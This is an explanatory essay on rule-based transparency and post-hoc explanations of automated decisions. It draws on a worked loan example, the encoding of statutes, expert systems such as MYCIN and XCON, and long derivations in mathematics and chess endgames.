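# Transparent rules and post-hoc explanations: what happens when an AI system's reasoning is too long for people to follow

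## What is a transparent recommendation, and what is a post-hoc explanation?

Banks, hospitals and courts use computer systems that recommend decisions, such as refusing a loan, ordering a scan or keeping a prisoner in custody. A system is transparent when people can inspect the actual rules and steps it uses. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision produced separately from the process that made it, and is usually much shorter than that process. A bank employee or a second program may write it. The account may match the process, but nothing guarantees that it does.

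Ideally, a recommendation would follow step by step from clear rules that everyone accepts. Anyone who disliked the result could check each step and either find a mistake or concede that the result was correct.

### Leibniz's proposal

That ideal is much older than computers. In *The True Method*, a draft from about 1677 that Lloyd Strickland translated in 2021, the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked why mathematicians avoid the endless disputes of other fields. He answered that they can test their claims easily, on paper, by working on signs instead of on things. For example, they can check that 1,677 times 365 makes 612,105 without laying out 365 heaps of 1,677 stones. Leibniz argued that if people had signs for all their thoughts as exact as the signs for numbers, they could settle any question open to reasoning in the same way. He would reply to a doubter, "Let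 us calculate, Sir", and they would soon settle the matter with pen and ink. The Latin for "let us calculate", *calculemus*, is now the usual name for the idea. Couturat, in *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2012), traces the phrase through several of the manuscripts. In one of them, two philosophers argue no more than two accountants would, and instead sit down at their abaci, with a friend to help if they like.

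Leibniz accepted that calculation could draw out only what the given facts support, which would sometimes be no more than a probability. But his ideal rests on two doubtful assumptions. He expected everyone to accept the new language quickly because it would be so useful, and he expected doubters to be able to check a calculation easily, by repeating it or running a quick test on it.

### A loan decided by four rules

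Suppose a bank's system reasons from four rules (the bank and its figures are invented):

1. If all monthly repayments together would exceed 40% of monthly income, the loan is a strain.
2. If the loan is a strain and the applicant has no guarantor, the application is high-risk.
3. If the application is high-risk, recommend refusal.
4. If the application is not high-risk, recommend approval.

These four lines are the system's rule base, the full set of explicit if-then rules or axioms from which it reasons. Now an applicant comes along who earns €2,000 a month. She already repays €500 a month on other debts, the new loan would cost her another €400 a month, and she has no guarantor. The system gets to its recommendation in three steps:

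- Her repayments would come to €900, which is 45% of €2,000, so the loan is a strain (rule 1).
- The loan is a strain and she has no guarantor, so the application is high-risk (rule 2).
- The application is high-risk, so the system recommends refusal (rule 3).

This is a derivation, the sequence of rule applications that leads from the facts of a case to a conclusion. The applicant can redo it by hand. If she wants to object, she can point to a wrong figure, a faulty step, or a rule she finds unreasonable, perhaps because the 40% seems arbitrary.

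The bank's letter to her, however, gives the reason as "income too low". There is some truth in this, because on €2,250 a month, with everything else unchanged, her repayments would have come to exactly 40% and the system would have recommended approval. But no rule sets a minimum income, and a few other applicants show how little can be inferred from the phrase.

| Applicant | Monthly income | Existing repayments | New repayment | Guarantor | Share of income | Recommendation |
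|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman in the example | €2,000 | €500 | €400 | no | 45% | refuse |
| Same income, no debts | €2,000 | €0 | €400 | no | 20% | approve |
| Same income and debts, with a guarantor | €2,000 | €500 | €400 | yes | 45% | approve |
| High income, heavy debts | €5,000 | €1,700 | €400 | no | 42% | refuse |

The letter leaves out her existing debts, the size of the loan, the 40% line and the guarantor. She could have won approval by clearing debts that cost her €100 a month, asking for a smaller loan at €300 a month, or persuading her brother to stand as guarantor, but from the letter she would conclude that she needs a pay rise.

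Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually did. (Many researchers call it fidelity, sometimes in the narrower sense of how often a stand-in model reproduces the original system's decisions.) Plausibility is the degree to which people find an explanation convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "Income too low" is very plausible, because most people know that banks look at income, but it is only partly faithful.

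Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than any other kind. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

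Explanations can also be local, covering a single decision or similar cases, or global, covering a system's behaviour on all inputs. The bank's letter is local, as are many of the explanations that people get from LIME and SHAP, two widely used programs that *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) lists among post-hoc methods. A global explanation of the same system might be "we refuse people whose repayments would take too much of their income". This summarises the system better than the letter does, but it is still wrong about the applicant with a guarantor.

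Some short explanations are completely accurate about what they cover. One kind is a sufficient reason, which is a set of facts about a case that determines the decision whatever the other facts are. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, add that the set must be minimal, meaning that every fact in it is needed. The refused applicant has one sufficient reason, made up of her income, her existing repayments, the new repayment and the lack of a guarantor. Given those four facts, she would be refused whatever her age, job and address. All four are needed, because some applicant who matched only three of them would get the loan, whichever three they were.

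A decision often has several sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and has at least one of an earlier application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has worked. "You passed and you have applied before" is enough to explain his admission, and so is "you passed and you have work experience". A letter that gave only one of these reasons would be accurate, but Greg would still not know that he also qualified for the other.

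### Lipton's three senses of transparency

The loan system is transparent in every sense, so it is a poor guide to harder cases. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished post-hoc explanation from transparency and divided transparency into three properties.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can work out its output from the input by hand in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but says human brains are limited enough to keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude.

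Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself, as "40% of monthly income" does. Lipton warns against accepting such readings too easily, even in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination looks meaningful, but it may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

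Algorithmic transparency, as Lipton used the term, concerns the procedure that trains the model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. When Lipton wrote, they had no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which compute their outputs through many layers of learned weights. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead apply the term to the path from input to output, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

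Lipton argued from these distinctions that rule-based systems, linear models and decision trees are not transparent by nature, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. With a calculator, a patient person could work out the answer of a network with a dozen weights in a few minutes. The same person might need days to find which of 50,000 if-then rules, each as clear as the bank's, apply to one applicant and in what order. The list of rules is still decomposable, since every rule makes sense when read alone, but it is no longer simulatable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* makes the same point, that with enough simple rules, nobody can reach the decision just by thinking it through.

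### Two kinds of length

"Too long to follow" can mean that the rule base is too long or that the derivation of a single decision is. Lipton noticed this difference in decision trees, which reach a verdict through a series of questions. Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of branches, so a tree with 20 questions for every applicant has 2^20 endpoints, a little over a million. That is too many for a person to read through, but each applicant answers only 20 questions and can check her own path quickly.

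A short set of rules can also lead to a long derivation. A mortgage repayment schedule needs about two rules: each month, add the interest to the balance, then subtract the payment. Over 30 years the bank applies them 360 times, and the derivation fills several pages.

Whether the length of one derivation or of the whole rule base matters depends on the question. A borrower checking whether the bank treated her correctly needs her own derivation and the rules it used. A regulator checking whether the bank treats everyone alike has to examine the whole rule base, even if each borrower's derivation is short.

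### Why some researchers find the usual division too coarse

People commonly sort models into transparent ones and black boxes, meaning systems that are secret or too complicated to understand. Héder, who writes on the philosophy of AI systems, points out that "black box" is an odd label for a neural network, since anyone who has the network can examine every bit of it and still not understand it. Héder prefers to call this "epistemic opacity". On this view, transparency in the plain sense of open rules and steps lets people inspect a system but doesn't ensure that they understand it.

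Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, replace the two categories with a spectrum on which a model's place depends on who is examining it. People can inspect a huge decision tree and still not understand it. Even a drawing of a tree can mislead. In a 2022 study that Sokol and Vogt cite, people asked to name the most important feature tended to pick the one at the top, which is not necessarily correct.

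They also defend some post-hoc accounts. "With a guarantor you would have got the loan" is a post-hoc explanation if a separate program produces it afterwards, yet it is entirely true of the bank's system. Jacovi and Goldberg question the other category, arguing that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim about a model until someone has tested it. Lipton himself had said that his division was not absolute. The division is still useful for recording where an explanation came from, but whether the explanation is true and whether its reader can use it have to be checked separately.

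### Knowing, following and understanding

A person who asks "why?" about a recommendation may want to know that it follows from the rules, to trace the steps herself, or to understand why the conclusion holds. Each aim requires a different kind of answer.

Knowing that a conclusion follows does not require reading the derivation. Leibniz's favourite quick test, casting out nines, already shows this. Add up the digits of each number until one digit remains: 1677 gives 3 and 365 gives 5. Their product, 15, gives 6, and so does 612,105. The multiplication has passed a test that nobody had to redo it for. (The test is crude, since the wrong answer 621,105 would pass as well.)

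A proof checker is the strict version, a small program that tests mechanically whether every step of a formal derivation obeys the rules. Mathematicians now use one called Lean. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) stresses that Lean checks the proof, not what the statement means, so someone still has to compare the formal statement with the claim people care about. At the bank, a checker could confirm that the refusal follows from the four rules, but someone would have to decide whether "income" should mean pay before or after tax.

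People can follow the steps of a derivation only if it is short enough. Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a competent person can read through it and check it. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) recounts how Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken challenged that notion in 1976 with a computer-assisted proof that four colours suffice for any map. The most extreme case so far is the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about 17 million lines of Lean according to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

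Following the steps does not always lead to understanding. A borrower can check all 360 lines of a mortgage schedule and still not see why so much of her early payments goes to interest. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, raises the same concern about machine-made proofs, because a formal check gives very strong assurance that a theorem follows from its assumptions but no physical insight into why it is true. Leibniz had already accepted a similar trade-off. On Couturat's reading, the person calculating in Leibniz's scheme stops thinking about what the signs mean, because nobody could get through a long deduction otherwise.

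What counts as understanding also depends on who is asking. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) give the example of a refused loan. "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason for the refusal, but it explains nothing to the applicant. They argue that a reason becomes an explanation only if it bears on the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. "Income too low" is roughly true, but it doesn't tell an applicant whose brother would have signed as guarantor that a guarantor could have helped. It is also no use to an auditor, who needs the three steps.

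## Why are clear rules that everyone accepts so hard to obtain?

The invented bank had its four rules from the start, and nobody disputed what they meant. A real bank has to write its rules and then get its staff, customers and regulator to interpret them the same way. Leibniz thought such agreement would come quickly. Since then, two groups have tried to write large rule bases for computers. One started with statutes, which are public, binding and already written down. The other started with the knowledge of doctors and engineers, much of which nobody had recorded.

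### Words with unclear edges

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) describes how generations of lawyers have since practised on the example. Hart thought the rule plainly covered a car. An ambulance, a stroller and a wheelchair are harder to classify. A word has a core of cases that everyone would include and an edge where competent speakers differ. Lawyers call this open texture. Nobody can list all the edge cases in advance, because some, such as delivery robots, don't exist when the drafter chooses the word.

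Defining a rule's terms still leaves unclear cases, because each definition introduces new words that have unclear cases of their own. Suppose a park bans vehicles and defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. The rule then allows strollers, but it also allows horse-drawn carriages and bans electric wheelchairs. If the park adds an exception for wheelchairs, it has to decide whether a mobility scooter counts as one.

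Lon Fuller, a legal theorist who replied to Hart, raised a different difficulty. He asked whether the rule would keep out a Second World War military truck that stands on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Most people would call the truck a vehicle, but the purpose of the rule creates doubt. If the authority wanted quiet and safe paths, it had no reason to keep out a truck that never moves. People can agree on what every word of a rule means and still disagree about whether it applies in a case like this.

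Drafters often leave words vague on purpose. A statute that names no particular device still applies when devices change, and a court can apply a general phrase to facts that no drafter foresaw. To remove all vagueness, a legislature would have to decide thousands of cases before anyone knew the details.

A programmer who turns a statute into code has to decide how to handle these words. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) faced this problem in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, when they translated most of a 1981 citizenship law into if-then rules that a computer could run. The law was fairly easy to translate because it depended little on other legislation and, when they began in the summer of 1983, no court decisions had yet complicated it. Even so, it left phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" undefined.

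To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards, replacing "citizen" with the conditions for being one and then replacing those with simpler conditions until it reaches ones that have no definition. Most of these are concrete, such as a date or place of birth, and the user can type in the answer. For the vague ones, the team chose the simplest method, which was to assume the condition holds and attach it to the result, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They also considered rules of thumb based on earlier cases but left them out, partly because such rules might not cover every case. The conditional answer is correct, but an official still has to judge Peter's character without help from the program.

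### Exceptions and conflicts

A clearly worded rule can still give a bad result in an unusual case. The usual remedy is to add an exception, which is another rule. Statutes often state a general rule and then list exceptions, as the citizenship law does in several places.

Sergot and colleagues handled most exceptions with a method called negation as failure. If the program fails to prove that an exception applies to a person after trying every way it can, it concludes that the exception doesn't apply. This is reasonable as long as the rule base covers every exception and the facts are available.

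The method breaks down for abandoned babies. The law presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, meaning one who was a British citizen or had settled in the country, unless someone shows the contrary. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program fails to show that the baby has a qualifying parent. By negation as failure it concludes that the baby has none, treats this as showing the contrary, and withholds citizenship, which is the opposite of what the drafters intended. The error arises because "not" can mean either that nobody has shown the parents to qualify or that somebody has shown that they don't. The team avoided the problem by having the user supply the negative facts about known parents, which they admitted was not entirely satisfactory.

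They also found a gap in the law itself. If the parents turn up a year later, and neither was a citizen or settled in the country when the child was born, the presumption no longer holds. The conclusion that the child is British must then be withdrawn too. The law had no provision for this, and its drafters seem not to have thought of it.

Later sections of the law kept forcing the team to change rules it had already written. For example, one section counts a man as the father only of his legitimate children, and another lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. The rules therefore had to record the date from which someone counted as a parent, and the team had to change every rule that mentioned parents. The complete law took about 500 rules. Once there were hundreds, it was largely a matter of luck whether a small change was easy to make.

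Two rules can also contradict each other. Suppose the bank adds one rule that an applicant with a guarantor is not high-risk and another that anyone who went bankrupt in the past three years is. Both sound sensible, but they conflict when a recent bankrupt has a guarantor. In defeasible logic, a kind of formal logic in which one rule can defeat another, a programmer can settle the conflict by declaring which rule is stronger. Without that declaration, the system draws no conclusion. The declaration is effectively a seventh rule of lending policy, added to the bank's first four and the two new ones, and managers who accepted both new rules may disagree about it. Similarly, people who accept several fair-sounding axioms for elections can find that the axioms conflict.

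*Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for law, also called Catala, that is built around general rules and their exceptions. A general rule holds unless a rule with higher priority displaces it, so a programmer can keep a provision and its exceptions apart, as the statute does. The developers used the language to write out complex sections of the US tax code and the calculation of French family benefits. They also proved that their method of translating Catala into ordinary program code preserves the meaning of what the programmer wrote, though this doesn't show that the programmer read the statute correctly.

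The developers say that citizens will be able to audit and understand the parts of the law that consist of calculations. This claim is more plausible for tax and benefits than for most law, because tax and benefit rules so often depend on amounts, ages and dates.

### Three people code the same statute

People who agree on the text of a law and the language in which to code it may still write different rules. Witt and colleagues tested this on Australian copyright law, in an experiment discussed in *ICAIL 2021*, a commentary on that year's conference on AI and law. The coders used a defeasible logic, which allows rules to have exceptions, with symbols for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The commentary calls the ability to handle exceptions "absolutely critical" if such systems are to be useful in practice.

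Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on a project to code legislation, took part over two weeks in late 2020. In the first week, each separately coded four sections on fair dealing, which allow people to use copyrighted works for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. They could not talk to one another. In the second week, they first met for two hours and agreed on a shared list of terms. Each then separately coded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. They had up to seven and a half hours for each week's coding.

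A program then compared the files in pairs. For each pair, it divided the number of terms the two coders shared by the average number they had written, and did the same for the rules. The researchers repeated the comparison after editing the files by hand to standardise names and tenses, remove words such as "the", and fix rules that would not run.

| What the program compared | Week 1, no contact | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
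|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise in shared terms is weak evidence of agreement, because all three coders started the second week with the same list. The rules are a better test, and even in the second week the coders had almost none in common before tidying. However, the program compared the text of the rules, not their meaning. It would count "If A or B, then C" as different from the equivalent pair "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", so the low figures exaggerate how much the coders disagreed about the law. The percentages also come from only three people, who coded different sections each week, so they can't be used to predict how other teams would do.

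Some of the differences did concern the law. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, while another split it in two. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the split version fits the case law better. Another provision lists five matters that a decision-maker "shall" have regard to. One of the three coders did not write these as obligations, although "shall" normally creates one.

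Nobody can settle such questions with authority before a dispute arises, because Australian courts interpret a statute only when they decide an actual case, and they do not advise programmers. Any coded version is therefore only one reading of the law, and a wrong reading can be expensive. Legal errors in the code of robodebt, the Australian government's automated system for claiming back welfare payments, led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false debts. The class action that followed ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

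### What experts leave out

Programmers who encode a statute at least have a written text to work from. Sergot and colleagues noted that this spared them what other researchers called "the critical bottleneck" in building an expert system, a program that uses explicit knowledge to perform at the level of a specialist in a narrow field. Builders of other expert systems first had to get that knowledge from the specialists.

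MYCIN, one of the earliest expert systems, was developed by a Stanford team in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, expected both experts and other users to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions, so MYCIN had commands for this. When the program requested a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see which rule would use it. After the program reached a conclusion, the doctor could enter a question beginning with HOW to see which rule had produced it.

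Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reproduces a consultation about a patient with meningitis. The program requests whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times and gets back one link of the chain each time:

- If the patient is not a compromised host, then the patient is not immunosuppressed (rule 343).
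- If the patient is not immunosuppressed, then the patient has not received corticosteroids (rule 395).
- If the patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is some evidence for three kinds of bacteria, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 (rule 543).

The doctor then answers that the patient is not a compromised host. Later, when asked how it had concluded that the patient had not received steroids, the program cites rule 395.

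These answers are faithful because they come directly from the rules in use, unlike the explanations that some later expert systems built separately from their reasoning. But they are less informative than they seem. Clancey discovered this when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. One rule was that a doctor should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN's rule didn't include this reason, so its answers to WHY could never include it either. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that when he joined the project, he knew what every word of the rule meant but still could not see why it was correct.

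Someone who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. Doctors avoid giving children tetracycline because it stains their teeth, but a doctor might use it if it were the only drug that could save a child's life. A program that has only the rule would still withhold the drug.

The rules also hid other choices. Some of them tested whether a patient was over 17 before testing for alcoholism, because the people who wrote them assumed that children are not alcoholics. MYCIN had no record of that assumption. It tried whole rules in numerical order, so sometimes one question came before another only because its rule had a lower number. According to Clancey, the weights in rules such as 543 generally mixed an estimate of probability with a judgement about costs and benefits. Two doctors might agree on how often a bacterium causes meningitis but disagree on how bad it would be to miss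 it. They would then want different weights, and the rule would not show why.

Experts' reasons are hard to record alongside their rules. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Others took so long, and were so tentative, that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Explanations also have no natural stopping point. Clancey noted that fully explaining the tetracycline rule soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. Some of the reasons people remember are also false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it is still a good way to remember the rule.

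By 1993 Clancey doubted the idea of extracting knowledge from experts. His team had imagined that experts kept it in their heads and programmers copied it out. He now thought they had been building new models of medicine, which people could justify or criticise in any number of ways as circumstances changed. If he was right, longer interviews would not have solved the problem, because the experts had no complete set of rules and reasons to give.

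### A rule base that never settled

XCON, first called R1, avoided many of these difficulties. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used it to check that customers' orders included all the necessary parts and to work out how the parts fitted together. People had little reason to dispute values or the meaning of words, since a computer with a missing part doesn't work. Experts should have been able to state all their rules for this task if they could do so for any.

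*The Formative Years* describes how McDermott built the first version of his configuration program from two manuals and conversations with an engineer. By April 1979 it had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later, to his surprise, it had about 750 rules, because the special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

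Experts stated most of this knowledge only after the program made a mistake. McDermott showed them its results, and they pointed out the errors and told him what it should have done. Each conversation usually led to several new rules, one for the mistake and others for situations the expert happened to connect with it. The experts could recognise a wrong configuration long before they could have listed all the rules for configuring a system correctly.

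The rule base kept growing, reaching about 3,500 rules after more than 50 person-years of work, according to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) in *Expert Systems*. They reported that slightly under 40% of the added rules made major refinements to the program's knowledge, and another 10% made minor ones. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended the job to things like laying out cables. So roughly half of the growth came from the company's new products and the extra work it wanted the program to do, not from what the experts had forgotten to mention.

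Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that there were 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is about eight or nine rules a day. Someone who had read and approved every rule in January would have had to review about half of them again by December.

XCON was nevertheless a commercial success. Bobrow and colleagues reported that it configured more than 97% of the orders for one family of computers, more accurately and consistently than before. Clear rules can therefore work well on a large scale without ever being finished. But by 1987 the company was finding the rules increasingly hard to change, although they still performed satisfactorily, and was developing a new rule language for XCON's successor.

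Sometimes no single expert knows all the rules. Bobrow and colleagues also described Pride, a system that helped Xerox engineers design the paper path inside copiers. Some engineers could produce plausible designs but could not analyse whether they met the requirements, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. The builders had to combine knowledge from both groups, so the finished rule base contained more than any one engineer could have checked from experience.

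### When a learned model supplies the facts

Every derivation begins with facts that it does not prove. In the citizenship program, these came from the user, from stored data or from a human expert, who might have to say whether someone had a right to live in Britain under an earlier law. Today they may also come from a learned model, a program that has picked up patterns from past examples. Héder writes that machine-generated models have replaced curated rule sets, and expects them to stay because they perform so well. Many systems combine the two by applying rules to a model's output.

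Suppose the bank drops its first two rules and buys a model trained on 200,000 past loans. The model uses 300 facts about an applicant to label the application "high-risk" or "not high-risk". The other two rules stay the same. The refused applicant's derivation now has a single step: her application is high-risk, so the system recommends refusal. This derivation is shorter than the old one and easy to follow, and a proof checker would accept it. Everyone may even agree that a bank should refuse high-risk applications. But she learns less about why she was refused, because "high-risk" now means that the model gave her application that label, whereas before it meant that her repayments would exceed 40% of her income and that she had no guarantor.

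A driverless car might likewise follow the rule "if a pedestrian is in the way, brake". Hardly anyone would object to it. The hard part is working out from the camera images whether a pedestrian is in the way, and the rule doesn't help with that.

A learned label also differs from a vague phrase such as "good character". An official who decides that Peter's character is bad can be made to give reasons, and Peter can reply to them, but there may be no comparable reason behind the output of the bank's model.

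Rules can still limit how a model's output is used. The bank could keep a rule that it never refuses an applicant with a guarantor, whatever label the model assigns. Such an applicant could then show that a refusal was a mistake without knowing anything about the model. The rules would not help an applicant without a guarantor, who would have to challenge the label itself.

### Rules that cover part of a question

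A rule base can be worth writing even if it is incomplete or not everyone accepts it. Sergot and colleagues argued that putting a law into logical form has many of its benefits even if no computer runs the result, because the work exposes ambiguities and gaps. The legal scholar Layman Allen had made a similar case in 1957. Sergot's team found, for example, that the citizenship law did not state when a person becomes a citizen. A reader can easily miss that gap, but the team noticed it when a later section forced them to put dates into their rules. When they demonstrated the program in January 1984, officials who had helped draft the law also said that such a tool could help with drafting.

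Their experience was encouraging in other ways too. They found fewer ambiguities than they had expected and could usually tell what the drafters had meant. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the controversial law's 73 pages into rules in two months without expert legal help. The team ran only a limited number of test cases, so it's hard to know how many errors remained.

Partial rules can also narrow an argument. If the program's answer is that Peter is a citizen provided he is of good character, he and the official no longer need to argue about his birth or his parents. Writing rules down can also expose hidden disagreements. Two of the copyright coders read "research or study" differently, which came to light only because both had written down their readings. Someone could then look up what the court had done. Similarly, two managers at the bank may both believe in lending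 only to people who can afford it, but when they write the rule, one proposes capping repayments at 40% of income and the other at 30%. They still disagree, but they can now check how borrowers between the two limits have fared, and an applicant who spends 35% of her income on repayments can see that the choice of limit decides her case.

This helps less the more a decision depends on the open words. In the citizenship law, those words appear only at the lowest level of detail, and most cases depend mainly on dates, places and parents. Tax and family benefits are similar. With fair dealing, the main question is often whether the use was fair, and a person still has to answer it after the rules have been coded. A decision to keep a prisoner in custody because he is "dangerous" is closer to fair dealing than to tax. The rules can settle who decides, by what date and on what evidence, but the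 judge and the prisoner's lawyer will mostly argue about the word "dangerous".

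## How do a few short rules produce very long derivations?

Suppose the bank has only a handful of rules, every word in them is precise, and its staff, customers and regulator accept them. The derivation behind an applicant's recommendation may still be too long for her to read, because its length depends on how many times the system applies the rules, which can be billions of times even if there are only four rules.

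### Chaining

In the simplest kind of growth, each step uses the result of the previous one, as in the mortgage schedule. The chain is long, but its length is predictable because doubling the years only doubles the number of steps.

Derivations grow much faster when every conclusion needs two earlier ones. Suppose the bank lends to companies under a single rule: a company is safe if its two biggest customers are safe. To assess one company, the bank has to assess its two customers, then their four customers, and so on. At the twentieth level, it may have to assess 1,048,576 companies.

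The bank has far less work if the same companies keep appearing. In the extreme case, each level contains only two companies, and both are the main customers of every company in the level above. The bank then has 41 companies to assess, provided it records each result and reuses it. If it reassesses a company each time it appears, it is back to more than a million assessments. Mathematicians reuse results in the same way with lemmas, which are intermediate results they prove once and then reuse.

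### Splitting into cases

To find out whether the rule base ever refuses someone the law protects, a regulator has to check every kind of applicant. If the outcome depends on 20 independent yes/no conditions, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Checking one per second without a break would take 12 days. With 30 conditions it would take 34 years, although no single check would be any harder.

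A single argument can cover many cases. For example, if the bank has a rule never to refuse an applicant with a guarantor, half the combinations can be settled in one line. The length of the derivation therefore depends on how many cases each argument can cover, which is hard to predict from the rules.

The best-known example is the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes how Alfred Kempe thought he had proved it in 1879 with only six cases. Every map contains a region with five neighbours or fewer, and Kempe argued that he could remove any such region, colour the rest of the map and put the region back. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood found that the argument failed for a region with five neighbours.

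Mathematicians repaired the proof by replacing Kempe's six cases with a long list of larger arrangements of regions. They had to show that every map contains at least one arrangement on the list, and that no smallest counterexample can contain any of them. Each proof since has used a different list. The newest proof is in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026).

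| Proof | Year | Arrangements on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Kempe (wrong) | 1879 | 6 |
| Appel and Haken | 1976 | 1,482 |
| Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas | 1997 | 633 |
| Steinberger | 2010 | 2,822 |
| Inoue and colleagues | 2026 | 8,202 |

These numbers differ because the proofs differ, not the theorem. Steinberger allowed only one simple type of arrangement, and so needed more of them. Inoue and colleagues wanted to prove something stronger, that every large map contains a great many such arrangements that don't touch one another. A program can then deal with many of them at once and colour a map of n regions in roughly n log n steps, compared with about n² for the 1997 method.

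Inoue and colleagues also had to show that the arrangements they needed always turn up, which meant considering more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods, a number with 31 digits. Their program sorted these into few enough groups to check, and all the checks took a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores. Every correct proof so far has relied on a computer, though Carsten Thomassen, one of the team, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof that doesn't.

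### A rule that applies and an option that is best

The bank needed three steps to refuse the woman in the first example. Each step showed that a rule applied to her, and nobody had to consider what else the bank might have done.

Suppose instead that the bank approves her loan and offers 20 features, such as insurance or a payment holiday, each of which she can take or leave. The bank follows one clear rule, which is to recommend the cheapest package that meets her needs. Showing that the recommended package meets her needs and costs €9,400 takes one calculation. Showing that it is the cheapest means ruling out all 1,048,575 other packages, because any one of them might meet her needs for less.

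If each feature adds a fixed amount to the price whatever else she chooses, 20 separate comparisons are enough to find the cheapest package, but they may not be if the insurer gives discounts for certain combinations. When they aren't enough, the bank's program has to search the possible packages, and a derivation of its result must include a reason for rejecting every other package, either individually or as part of a group. If the program examined only 5,000 packages, the derivation would be shorter, but it would show only that the chosen package was the cheapest of those 5,000.

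Many recommendations claim that one option is better than all the others. Showing that a scan is appropriate under the guidelines may take only a few steps, but showing that a treatment is the best one for a patient involves comparing it with every other treatment.

### Forced wins in chess

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and anyone who knows them can quickly check that a move is legal. Showing that a move wins by force is harder, because White needs only one good move at each turn but must have an answer to every possible Black reply. In one ending with a king and queen against a lone king, White moves the king forward, Black has two legal replies, and White can checkmate after either. If Black always had five replies, a mate in ten moves could have 5^9, or 1,953,125, branches. Showing that this was also White's fastest win would require checking White's other moves too.

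Programs have worked out the result of every position in chess endings with few pieces. *Op1*, a post by the free chess site Lichess, explains that they work backwards from checkmate. In outline, a program marks the positions in which Black is checkmated, then those from which White can reach a marked position in one move, then those from which every Black move leads to a marked position, and so on. Each result follows in one short step from the results of positions one move away. The program stores each position only once, however many lines of play pass through it, so its result can be reused like a lemma. Even so, the complete tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, cover about 420 trillion positions.

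Some of the wins in these tables take hundreds of moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that two knights can need 115 moves to beat a single pawn. The longest forced mate with six pieces takes 262 moves, and the longest with seven takes 549. In a tournament many such wins would end as draws, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who has computed many of the eight-piece endings, found nothing longer than 584 moves, although people had expected a mate in more than 1,000.

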